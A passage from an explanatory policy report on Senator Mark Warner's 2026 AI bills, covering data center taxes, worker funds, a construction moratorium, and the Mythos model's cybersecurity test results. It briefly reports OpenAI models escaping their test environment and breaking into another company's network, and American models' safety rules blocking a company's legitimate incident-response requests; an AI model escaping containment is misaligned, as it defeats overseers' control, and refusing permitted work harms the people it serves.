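| Only those who switch from business | 40,000 | $1.6 billion | $40,000 |
| Everyone in the class who studies nursing | 110,000 | $4.4 billion | $110,000 |

The cheaper version would cost $1.6 billion a year once it had four classes enrolled. That is close to the $1.8 billion cost Mathematica reports for the adult and dislocated worker programs, which serve about 7 million people.

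The cheaper version would also be easy to exploit. A freshman who had always meant to study nursing could enroll in business first, then collect the payment for switching. Paying every nursing student would solve that problem and be fairer to those who chose nursing without being paid to, but most of the money would then go to students who would have studied it anyway.

Neither figure includes teaching. If clinical training took up the last two years of the degree, 80,000 extra students would eventually be doing it at once. At ten students per group, that would mean 8,000 more groups, each needing an instructor and a ward that would accept it.

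### Four years to graduate, two years to the deadline

A freshman who started college in the autumn of 2026 will normally graduate in the spring of 2030, two years after the deadline for Warner's forecast. His forecast largely depends on the classes of 2026 and 2027, who were already seniors and juniors when he spoke, so paying freshmen could not help them. The first new nurses would start work just as he expects the worst to be ending.

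A faster version would pay people who have already graduated. Many nursing schools run accelerated courses for people with a degree in another subject. These usually take 12 to 18 months, although a business graduate may first need classes in subjects like anatomy. Someone who failed to find office work in the summer of 2026 could become a nurse by the end of 2028, and the money would go to a person AI might have harmed instead of an 18-year-old who might have done well in business. But accelerated courses need the same scarce teachers and clinical places, so a large share of the money would have to go to nursing schools and hospitals before paying students could help.

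## Taxing data centers or pausing their construction

Warner wants the AI industry to help pay for the workers it displaces. At the conference in April, he asked who should pay: the chipmaker, the company that develops the model, the business that uses it, or the data center where it runs. He leaned toward the data center. In July he introduced two bills that would take a tax break away from AI data centers, and one would put the proceeds into a fund for workers.

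Taxing data centers is sensible, but the tax break Warner picked mostly affects when companies pay their taxes. The government would collect billions of dollars more at first, but lower tax payments later would offset most of that gain.

### Why the data center

One reason appears in the bill that would create the fund, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S. 5055. Its statement of purpose ties the money to AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". This fits Warner's expectation that AI will do a great deal of good, because a tax on each use would discourage hospitals from using AI to read scans as well as banks from using it to replace analysts.

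Many of Warner's constituents are also angry about data centers. He told Virginia reporters in July that the subject was "already red hot" in the state, Belmore reported. He had floated the tax at an AI summit in Washington before he had a bill, and Blockport's *Sen. Mark Warner floats data center tax for worker retraining* described the money as going to local programs. Communities that put up with a data center would then get at least some worker training in return.

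Taxing data centers also has practical advantages. A data center is easy to find and hard to move, and its electricity use is metered. A tax on chips would require the government to separate those used for AI from those used for games or weather forecasting. A tax on model developers would miss foreign companies whose models Americans can download for free. A tax on business users would require the government to measure how much AI each of them uses.

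The choice matters less than it seems, because all four are part of the same supply chain. A data center that pays more tax will try to charge the model developer more, and the developer will try to charge its customers more. How much each ends up paying depends on its bargaining power.

The main weakness is that a data center in another country can serve American customers. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), a rival plan, leaves that problem for further study, though it includes a rule for data centers in space.

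### Virginia's tax break

Virginia's politicians spent much of the first half of 2026 fighting over how much tax data centers should pay. Since 2010, the state has exempted operators that meet investment and job targets from sales tax on the computer equipment and software they buy or lease. The exemption runs until 2035, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia General Assembly Proposes To Eliminate Sales And Use Tax Exemption*. At northern Virginia's 6% sales tax, a company saves $60 million on every $1 billion of equipment, and saves again when it replaces the equipment a few years later.

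Dogwood's *Billion-dollar data center tax break preserved in budget deal* (2026) put the total saving at $1.6 billion in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* put it at nearly $2 billion for the 2025 fiscal year.

Democrats were divided. Those in the state Senate, led by Louise Lucas, wanted to end the exemption early, while the House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to keep it. Spanberger's office was wary of "going back on Virginia's commitments" to companies that had already invested, according to PBS. The state tax department counted more than $80 billion of investment by the industry. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said taxing data centers would "effectively halt investment". Trade groups often make such claims, but a 6% tax is enough to make a company look at other states, many of which have similar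 exemptions.

The Senate then proposed a fee on data centers' backup diesel generators, but that failed too. Bloomberg Law reported that the fee would raise $582 million in its first year and $1.2 billion in its second. On 22 June the legislature passed a compromise that kept the exemption and added a tax on the electricity data centers use. The vote was 23–16 in the Senate and 71–22 in the House, according to WTOP (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) called the tax unprecedented.

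Virginia taxes the electricity data centers use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, whether they buy it or generate it themselves. Spanberger signed the budget on 30 June, and the tax took effect the next day. If it raises more than $600 million in a year, the state refunds the excess, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

A 100-megawatt data center running at full power all year would pay about $9.6 million. The state would reach the cap when its data centers used a total of about 55 billion kilowatt-hours, and further growth would bring in no extra money. At most, the tax would recover three-eighths of the $1.6 billion that the exemption saved companies in 2025.

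David Suetterlein, a Republican state senator, complained that working Virginians faced a sales tax increase while the world's largest corporations paid no sales tax on their data centers. Sam Rasoul, a Democratic delegate, called the budget agreement "a great step forward" (WSLS, 2026). The agreement also orders a study of the exemption (Electric 94.9, *Budget agreement reached in Virginia*), and state senators have vowed to keep trying to repeal it (Andrews, 2026, *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk*).

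Whatever its faults, Virginia's tax brings in money every year that the data centers run. Warner's federal bills rely on a change that doesn't.

### How bonus depreciation works

A company pays tax on its profit, so deducting its costs lowers its tax. It ordinarily has to spread the deduction for long-lasting equipment over several years, but bonus depreciation lets it deduct the whole cost at once. According to Compute Law Blog, Congress made the full deduction permanent in 2025 for equipment acquired after 19 January of that year, and it covers servers, AI chips, networking gear and cooling equipment.

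Suppose a company spends $1 billion on servers and has enough profit to use all its deductions. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the servers will eventually save it $210 million in tax either way. The standard schedule for five-year equipment spreads the savings over six tax years because it counts the first as half a year.

| Year | Tax saved with bonus depreciation | Tax saved on the ordinary schedule | Extra tax the company pays if it loses the bonus |
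|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $210.0 million | $42.0 million | $168.0 million |
| 2 | 0 | $67.2 million | −$67.2 million |
| 3 | 0 | $40.3 million | −$40.3 million |
| 4 | 0 | $24.2 million | −$24.2 million |
| 5 | 0 | $24.2 million | −$24.2 million |
| 6 | 0 | $12.1 million | −$12.1 million |
| Total | $210.0 million | $210.0 million | 0 |

Removing the bonus therefore raises the government's revenue by $168 million in the first year and lowers it by the same total over the next five, so the only lasting gain is the interest. At 5% a year, the slower deductions are worth about $193 million to the company on the day it buys the servers, so losing the bonus costs it about $17 million, or 1.7% of the price.

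This small number weakens the arguments on both sides, because the limit would raise little lasting revenue and would probably not drive much investment away. A company that wants $1 billion of AI servers is unlikely to give them up because they effectively cost 1.7% more. Virginia's sales tax exemption is worth more than three times as much on the same equipment.

### The tax section of Warner's fund bill

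The tax section of S. 5055 follows 46 pages about training and data. It would end bonus depreciation for any property used in an "AI data center". The bill defines this as a building or group of buildings dedicated to computing, with at least one graphics processing unit (the type of chip that does most AI calculations) and at least 20% of its use devoted to AI. The change would apply only to property that companies start using after the bill becomes law.

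Once a year, the Treasury would calculate the extra revenue the change had raised over the previous 12 months and transfer that amount to the fund. Both the transfers and the tax change would end five years after enactment.

The other bill is the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S. 5054. It would also end bonus depreciation for the same kind of building, but permanently and with an exception for buildings that earn a Gold or Platinum rating under LEED, a green building certification system. It would not send any money to the fund.

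Both bills would "exempt" AI data centers from bonus depreciation, a confusing way of saying they would take the tax break away. The summary on the bill-tracking site PRIA, *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, wrongly describes the tax section as an expansion of the break.

Warner's office presented the bills together in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), but they are poorly coordinated. Both would add a paragraph with the same number to the same section of the tax code, and neither mentions the other. If Congress passed S. 5054 first, most of the extra revenue would already be coming in when S. 5055 took effect. The fund would receive only the increase caused by S. 5055's own amendments, so on a literal reading it would get little more than the revenue from LEED-certified buildings. An additional sentence or two could fix this.

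### Illustration 4: five years on, five years off

Suppose companies buy $1 billion of AI servers every year, and bonus depreciation comes back for new purchases when the five-year limit ends.

| Change in federal revenue | 1st year | 2nd year | 3rd year | 4th year | 5th year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the limit applies | +$168.0 million | +$100.8 million | +$60.5 million | +$36.3 million | +$12.1 million | +$378 million |
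| After it ends | −$168.0 million | −$100.8 million | −$60.5 million | −$36.3 million | −$12.1 million | −$378 million |

The extra revenue shrinks each year because companies are also deducting part of the cost of earlier purchases. After the fifth year, they can deduct the full cost of new servers immediately while still deducting the cost of old ones, so the government loses what it gained. By then the fund would have received the gain, and ordinary taxpayers would cover the loss.

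The best available estimate comes from Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, published by the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes higher taxes on investment. They expect S. 5054 to raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, with $29.7 billion of that in the first five years, and to lose money from 2034. The early gains would shrink faster if real investment were not growing. The total could range from $17.5 billion to about $47 billion, depending mainly on how many data centers pass the 20% test and how many get a LEED certificate.

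The central estimate assumes that 10% of the affected data centers would qualify for the LEED exception. S. 5055 has no such exception, so under otherwise the same assumptions it would raise about $33 billion over five years, or $6.6 billion a year. That is more than three times the annual cost of the existing federal programs for adult and dislocated workers.

The tax would raise money, but the industry would be lending most of it to the government. Borrowing to pay for a temporary crisis is reasonable, and Warner expects the worst to be over in a few years. But the Treasury could borrow by selling more bonds, without a data center tax. If Warner wants AI companies to bear the cost of the transition, he needs a tax that they don't later get back.

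Lautz and colleagues also object that the limit would complicate the tax code and could push AI investment abroad. The complaint about complexity is fair, because Warner's text does not explain how to measure the 20%, which could be a share of floor space, electricity or computing time. The worry about investment is harder to reconcile with their own model, in which the long-run economy shrinks by less than 0.05%.

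### What the fund would pay for

S. 5055 would create a National Workforce Transition Board in the Labor Department, with members from business, labor, government and education. The board would publish a yearly strategy identifying the jobs and places AI is most likely to change, and recommend how to spend the fund. It could only advise, and the Secretary of Labor would make the decisions.

The data center money would stay in the Treasury, invested in government bonds, until Congress passed a spending bill to release it. The money would not reach workers automatically, and Congress could leave it in the Treasury.

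The most familiar use of the fund is individual training accounts, the vouchers that federal job centers already offer. Warner's version drops the usual requirement that workers show other grants fell short, and the usual priority for low-income applicants. Both changes would help an unemployed graduate from a comfortable family, but a job center would still have to agree that job-search help alone was unlikely to be enough.

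Another part, which resembles his nursing idea, could let states use the money to pay for degrees and other credentials in fields that need workers. Students would pay a third of the cost when they enroll and another third only if they drop out. For a $30,000 accelerated nursing course, that means $10,000 at the start and another $10,000 for dropping out. This gives students a strong reason to finish, but a graduate with no job may struggle to find the first $10,000.

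Employers could also get grants to keep or retrain workers whose jobs AI is likely to change, or to help them move to other jobs. To qualify, a company would have to identify these workers and describe how AI is changing its need for staff. It would also have to sign an agreement with the Labor Department that sets targets and lets the government recover misused money. The grants would give companies a financial reason to disclose in writing what Warner complains executives tell him only in private.

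Some companies would take the grants to keep workers they were going to keep anyway. Grants for keeping existing workers also wouldn't help the graduates in Warner's forecast, who haven't been hired yet.

Perhaps the best part of the bill is that workers don't have to show that AI was the main cause of their trouble. A program that required proof would turn away people like the graduate who missed out at the insurance company, where even the managers could only guess whether AI was the reason.

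Instead, the Labor Department would decide which groups get priority using data such as unemployment claims, wage records and entry-level hiring. The priority groups include recent graduates and entry-level workers facing "declining hiring conditions", as well as workers exposed to "animation", presumably a slip for automation. The fund would therefore help some people whose problems have nothing to do with AI, but that seems a minor drawback compared with having to investigate every case.

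### Would the government screw this up too?

Warner said in April that a traditional government program would fail. This one would do several things that the old vouchers often did not. Training partnerships would get priority if employers promised to interview or hire the people who finish. Training providers would have to show how many of their students complete the course, find work and earn a decent wage. The fund could also pay for child care and transportation, and government auditors would review the program within three years.

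But much of the money would go through the local boards that run the existing system. They would choose from the same state lists of training providers, and each area would get the same share of the voucher money as it gets now. The current formulas weight unemployment and poverty heavily, so a suburb with many laid-off analysts could get less than a town where AI has had little effect. The plan no longer includes Warner's original idea of paying for training near the data centers.

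The bill also lets the Secretary decide how to divide the money between its programs, apart from $3 million for a study of labor data. The Secretary could put nearly everything into industry partnerships, which have done well in trials, or into ordinary vouchers, which have not. The design is better than the system it builds on, mainly because the people Warner is worried about would be eligible, but how well it would train them depends on choices the bill leaves to others.

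The five-year limit makes those choices harder. Each transfer covers the previous 12 months, so the fund would start almost empty, and the transfers and the authority to spend the money would end on the same day. If the bill were enacted in early 2027, the first full transfer would come in early 2028, just before the deadline for Warner's forecast. A student who started a four-year degree then would graduate after the program had ended.

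### Disclosure for the neighbors

S. 5054 does more to require disclosure than to tax data centers. Data centers that need at least 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 homes, would have to report their water and electricity consumption, emissions and backup power every year. New ones would have to file estimates six months before opening. The government would publish the reports, and an operator that knowingly failed to file one could face a fine of up to $100,000 a day. By contrast, Warner has announced no penalty for withholding information under his bill on AI-related job losses.

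According to Belmore, Warner said in July that what was "driving people the craziest" was that residents often didn't know what their local government had given up to attract a data center. He wanted all the confidentiality agreements opened before any deal. His bill would override them only for the information it lists, which includes water rights, power contracts and zoning exceptions but not local tax breaks. It expressly allows companies to keep anything else confidential, so residents might still not learn what their county had given up.

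### The case for a pause

The bill that Warner called "idiocy" in March would stop data center construction altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed it. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 4214, on 25 March as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

Its case rests largely on public statements by AI and business leaders. The findings quote Dario Amodei on the loss of half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who said that most white-collar work would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. They also cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10% to 20%. Sanders takes at face value the kind of forecast that Warner thinks executives have been toning down. But these are predictions,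 some from people with products to sell, and the period Suleyman gave will have ended by the autumn of 2027.

The moratorium would cover upgrades as well as new buildings, and would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, preventing job losses due to AI, and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. Data centers built afterwards could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment, or receive subsidies, and would need the consent of the local community.

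Nobody knows how to meet some of these conditions. Warner says he has not seen a solution to the job losses, so a pause until Congress prevents them could last a very long time. The conditions make more sense as leverage, because an industry that could not build new data centers would have a strong reason to support regulation it might otherwise resist.

Warner replied that the tools are already available. That is true, and the bill would not withdraw any models or close any data centers. If today's models are enough to cause the job losses he fears, a pause would come too late to prevent many of them.

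But his forecast also requires millions of people and companies to use AI much more than they do now. That takes more computing power, as does training better models. A pause could slow both adoption and training, though it could not reverse what has already happened. Slowing down should appeal to Warner, because his main fear is that jobs will disappear before new ones arrive.

His better argument is that China, in his view, would not slow down. The bill tries to deal with this by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without similar laws. At present that would probably mean every country, including close allies, and it would not stop China from making its own chips. The bill's findings quote Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as open to slowing down, but both said other countries would have to do the same. Warner plainly doesn't expect an international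 agreement to slow down, but anyone who thinks one is possible has a reason to take the pause seriously.

A pause would also eliminate jobs. Warner told reporters in July that electricians, plumbers and others who build and power data centers were likely to gain from AI, as Belmore noted. These jobs are among the few he can recommend to young people with much confidence.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In Virginia, the Chesapeake Climate Action Network has also called for a pause on new data centers, according to WSLS. Senate Republicans blocked a vote in November on a narrower measure to ban data centers from public lands, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026). By a large margin, the House passed a much milder bill that would make state regulators consider charging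 data centers for the full cost of their power, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026).

### Kelly, Wyden and Warren

Other Democrats have their own plans to make the industry pay. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate has jumped to "which tax?" before settling what the tax is for. Their complaint fits Warner's bills quite well, since S. 5054 uses the tax code to encourage greener buildings and S. 5055 uses it to raise money. S. 5054 would raise less revenue as more data centers earned a LEED certificate.

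Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has the plan closest to Warner's. His bill would create an AI Horizon Fund, paid for by the industry, to support job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office, quotes supporters including the president of the Teamsters union and Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. McEntarfer liked that the bill covers people starting out as well as those who lose a job mid-career.

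Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, would also end bonus depreciation for new data centers, and would add a tax on their operators' gross receipts, or total revenue before costs. His staff suggested a rate in the low single digits. Unlike a limit on bonus depreciation, this tax would raise money every year, and companies would not get it back.

It would also be a much heavier burden. If a data center takes in $100 million and spends $90 million, a 4% tax on receipts takes $4 million of its $10 million profit. A data center that made only $2 million on the same receipts would owe twice its profit. The real estate industry objects in Roundtable Weekly that removing bonus depreciation and other general tax rules would single data centers out for a penalty. That is fair, since a bakery buying ovens can use bonus depreciation too. Wyden's staff reply that companies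 are already building so fast that they don't need the incentive.

Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts has proposed a tax on the energy data centers use, with the largest operators paying the most. She set out the plan in an article for Time, alongside a wealth tax and higher corporate taxes, according to Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*. An energy tax is easy to calculate. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the rate in a House bill described by Thomson Reuters, data centers that used 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year would pay $3 billion a year. That is less than half of what Warner's limit might raise annually at first, but the energy tax would keep raising money.

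| Proposal | Who would pay | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, S. 5055 | AI data centers, mostly by paying tax earlier | Fund training and employer grants for five years | Introduced 21 July; no cosponsors |
| Warner, S. 5054 | AI data centers without a high LEED rating | Encourage efficiency and require disclosure | Introduced 21 July; no cosponsors |
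| Sanders, S. 4214 | No new tax | Stop construction until Congress passes new laws | Referred to the Commerce Committee, 25 March |
| Kelly | AI industry | Fund training and a stronger safety net | Introduced in September |
| Wyden | Data center operators | Fund help for workers; a companion bill would expand unemployment benefits | Drafts published 23 October |
| Warren | Data centers, by energy use | Fund worker protections and social programs | Set out in an article |

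Wyden's companion bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would provide the quickest help because it pays people while they look for work. Its cosponsors include Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Warren, and Michael Bennet of Colorado, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Unemployment benefits would last at least 26 weeks in every state, and 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%. Workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, considered the bill unlikely to get through a committee that Republicans control.

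The 8.5% trigger is based on overall unemployment, so it would be nearly useless in the crisis Warner predicts. Suppose all six graduating classes in the New York Fed's age group, about 12 million people, were in the labor force and their unemployment rate rose from 5.2% to 30%. That would add about three million unemployed people and raise the national rate from 4.2% to about 6%, so Warner's forecast could come true in full without triggering the longer benefits. Most new graduates can't claim ordinary benefits anyway, so the part of the bill that matters most to them is a separate "jobseeker's allowance" for people unemployment insurance doesn't cover.

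## Mythos and the cybersecurity warning

Warner told the April conference that Mythos could "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems". The tests that Anthropic and the British government published that month support the narrower claim that Mythos could find serious flaws in software that nearly everyone uses and could sometimes take over a simulated company network that nobody was defending. Warner receives classified briefings, so he may have had better evidence than the public. But the one briefing he has described seems to have been less dramatic than he made it sound.

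### What Mythos could do

Large programs almost always contain mistakes, and some let an outsider steal data or take control of a computer. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability and code that uses it an exploit. The software's maker fixes the vulnerability with a patch, which every user then has to install. An expert used to need days or weeks to find a serious vulnerability in well-tested software, and fewer people could write a working exploit. Mythos could do both with little human help.

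Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, nine days before Warner spoke. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, not from specific training, so other developers' models were likely to acquire it soon.

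More than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched at the time of the announcement. A general release would have let criminals look for the same holes while they were open. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave early access and up to $100 million of free use to organizations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations had access, of which Anthropic had named only 12. Those with access were mainly using the model to search their own systems for flaws.

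Finding flaws early only helps if people install the patches. In a statement from his office, *Warner Statement on Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Senator Mark Warner praised the companies involved and hoped that industry would "correspondingly accelerate and reprioritize patching". By November he was worried about what happens when everyone patches at once.

### What the tests measured

The table compares Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model on general release at the time. Anthropic ran the first two tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran the third.

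| Test | Conditions | Mythos | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for the Firefox browser | Flaws already found; some of the browser's protections left out; several hundred attempts | 181 working exploits | 2 |
| Attacking open-source programs | About 1,000 projects | Complete control of 10 fully patched targets | None |
| Taking over a simulated company network | 32 steps; no active defenders | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never finished; 16 steps on average |

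The Firefox result shows how sudden the improvement was, but a real attacker would still have had to get past the protections that the test left out. The ten fully patched programs are better evidence of danger, because nobody had told Mythos where their flaws were. Its vulnerability reports were also not just false alarms, since human experts checked 198 of them and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%.

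The British test is closest to what Warner described, since it involved breaking into a whole network. The institute estimated that the task would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model had finished it before. Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. It failed to finish another simulation, built around industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the office computers rather than in the machinery.

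The simulated network had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, whereas Warner's claim was about the best-defended systems in the country.

### Illustration 5: how much the missing defenders matter

Ten attempts is a small sample, so with three successes, the true success rate on that network could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try more than once, and even at a 7% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 52%.

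Defenders change the result much more than sample size does. Suppose the true success rate without defenders is 30%, and each of the 32 steps has some chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attempt. These alarm rates are invented because nobody has published real ones for Mythos.

| Chance of an alarm at each step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 97% |
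| 5% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 10% |

The last column describes attacks on ten different organizations better than ten attacks on the same one, because an organization that catches an intruder will usually fix the weakness the intruder used. The test results are therefore more worrying for a country with many small hospitals and town governments, few of which have anyone watching their networks at night, than for an intelligence agency. Warner used the kind of system an intelligence agency has as his example, probably because it sounds more frightening.

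### What the head of the NSA told him

On 11 June Warner said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads the military's Cyber Command. The remark spread after The Economist reported it in an article about government restrictions on Anthropic's models. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes it at length.

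Rudd was in a good position to know. Axios had reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, even though the Defense Department, which includes the agency, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By early June, about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use the model, according to a Financial Times report that Small Wars Journal (2026) summarized.

But International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* pointed out that Warner was repeating a private conversation, and that no agency had publicly confirmed it. An unnamed American official then told The Economist's journalist that Warner had misunderstood. The official said Rudd did talk about hours, not weeks, but was describing a red-team exercise, an authorized attack on an organization's own systems to find weak points. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's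 powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* also described a controlled security evaluation. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* set out to correct social media claims that AI had hacked the NSA.

The official confirmed the speed but not the break-in that many people imagined. In a breach, someone gets into a working system without permission and may copy or destroy what is there. In a test, the owner decides where the attackers start and what they may touch, and afterwards gets a list of things to fix. The newsletter Virtual Uncle infers that the NSA used replicas of its networks, but the official mentioned only tests of internal networks.

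Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a foreign hacker would first have to reach one, perhaps through a disloyal employee or a supplier's equipment. If the NSA's testers started on the network, the exercise showed how fast someone with Mythos could take over the systems inside it, but not whether an outsider could get in.

Faster intrusions would be bad news. If security staff usually take three days to notice an intruder, they will catch one who needs three weeks to reach the important files but not one who needs three hours. Spies sometimes get inside secret networks, and the government relies partly on having time to find them.

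Warner's April and June claims are similar enough that both may come from the same briefing. If so, the correction weakens the April claim too. The correction is also a reason to be careful with the hiring stories he heard from executives, since he may have misheard some of those.

### A voluntary system and a sudden order

Warner used Rudd's account to argue for compulsory testing. "Thank God it was Anthropic," he said of Mythos, meaning that a less ethical chief executive might have released such a model without telling anyone. His argument still holds after the correction because it depends on what Mythos could do in a test. Voluntary testing is least effective for the company most likely to cause trouble, since that company can decline to take part.

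Warner had already called in April for testing before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited companies to let the government test frontier models for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before release. In *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, he supported having the NSA lead voluntary evaluations and noted that his committee had included the idea in its last three annual intelligence bills. But he called the order a "rehash" of older proposals, including the 2023 order that Trump had rescinded on his first day back in office.

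Warner also worried that the administration might use the testing partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products for political reasons. His own later bills raise the same problem, because a government that can demand a model before release has more opportunities to pressure its developer, whether or not the law lets it block the release.

On 10 June he introduced a more modest measure, the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act. It would make the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, update the government's security plans for 16 sectors within nine months and every two years after that. CISA would also have to assess each sector's exposure to AI-enhanced attacks. A presidential memorandum already calls for updates every two years, but some plans are more than a decade old, according to *Warner Introduces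 Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner. The document cites Mythos as a reason to act.

The bill is sensible, since a ten-year-old plan is hard to justify. But a plan alone doesn't fix security flaws, and two years is a long time in this field, since Anthropic announced two newer models within about two months of Mythos.

Those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, led to the first serious clash over who controls access. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Some trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the order on 30 June.

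Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about this on 4 August in a letter to senior officials, which his office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns. But they objected that it had cited an undisclosed danger, later described as a narrow "jailbreak" (a way to make a model ignore its safety rules), and then negotiated the solution in private. They asked what standard the government applies, which laws it relies on, and how a company can appeal.

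Virtual Uncle argues that Rudd's remark reveals that the real reason for the order was that the models were too good at hacking. That is possible, but it doesn't fit well with the order ending on 30 June, when the models were presumably about as good at hacking as they had been on 12 June.

The senators also feared that sudden shutdowns would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order, though this is better evidence of investors' expectations than of customers' behavior. Their other example has little to do with the order. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network. That company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models' safety rules blocked its requests for help. The senators blamed those rules partly on labs overreacting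 to an unpredictable government.

Warner's support for compulsory testing is consistent with his objection to the June order. He wants the government to have the power to require testing, but under a law that tells companies in advance how it will use that power.

### The July bill

Warner's first attempt at such a law was the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, S. 5061, part of the July package that also contained his worker and data center bills. The bill would require developers of the most dangerous models to give the NSA access at least 21 days before release. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, developers would hand over the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the software needed to run it.

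The bill would cover models based on what they can do rather than how much computing power went into them. This seems right, given that Mythos developed hacking skill without special training. A new board would design the tests that determine which models are covered, and developers would have to list those models in a public registry.

The NSA could not stop a release, however. It would share "relevant guidance" with the developer, who could ignore it. If the agency had not finished testing after 21 days, the company could sell the model. A developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but only after a warning and seven days to comply. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which would hurt a small company, but a large one in a hurry to release its model might accept it.

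The timing is a bigger weakness. The 21 days end when a company puts the model on the market, but OpenAI's July incident happened during an internal evaluation. A rule about releases doesn't address damage a model causes before it goes on sale, so the government needs to know what happens inside the labs.

### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

Warner addressed this in his next bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which he introduced on 24 September with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii. It would require frontier developers to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. They would also need safety plans, and a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs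 feted at White House* (2026).

| Measure | Who would get access to the model | How long before release | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | Federal government | Up to 30 days | No |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (21 July) | NSA | At least 21 days | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (24 September) | AI Safety Board | At least 45 days | Yes |

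Warner wanted the Senate to pass the September bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that skips the usual committee work and fails if a single senator objects. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he told Virginia reporters on the day he introduced it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). He made the request on 29 September, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) confirms that Cruz blocked the September bill, which is easy to confuse with the July one.

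Cruz told the Senate that he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he warned against legislating hastily while the country was racing China.

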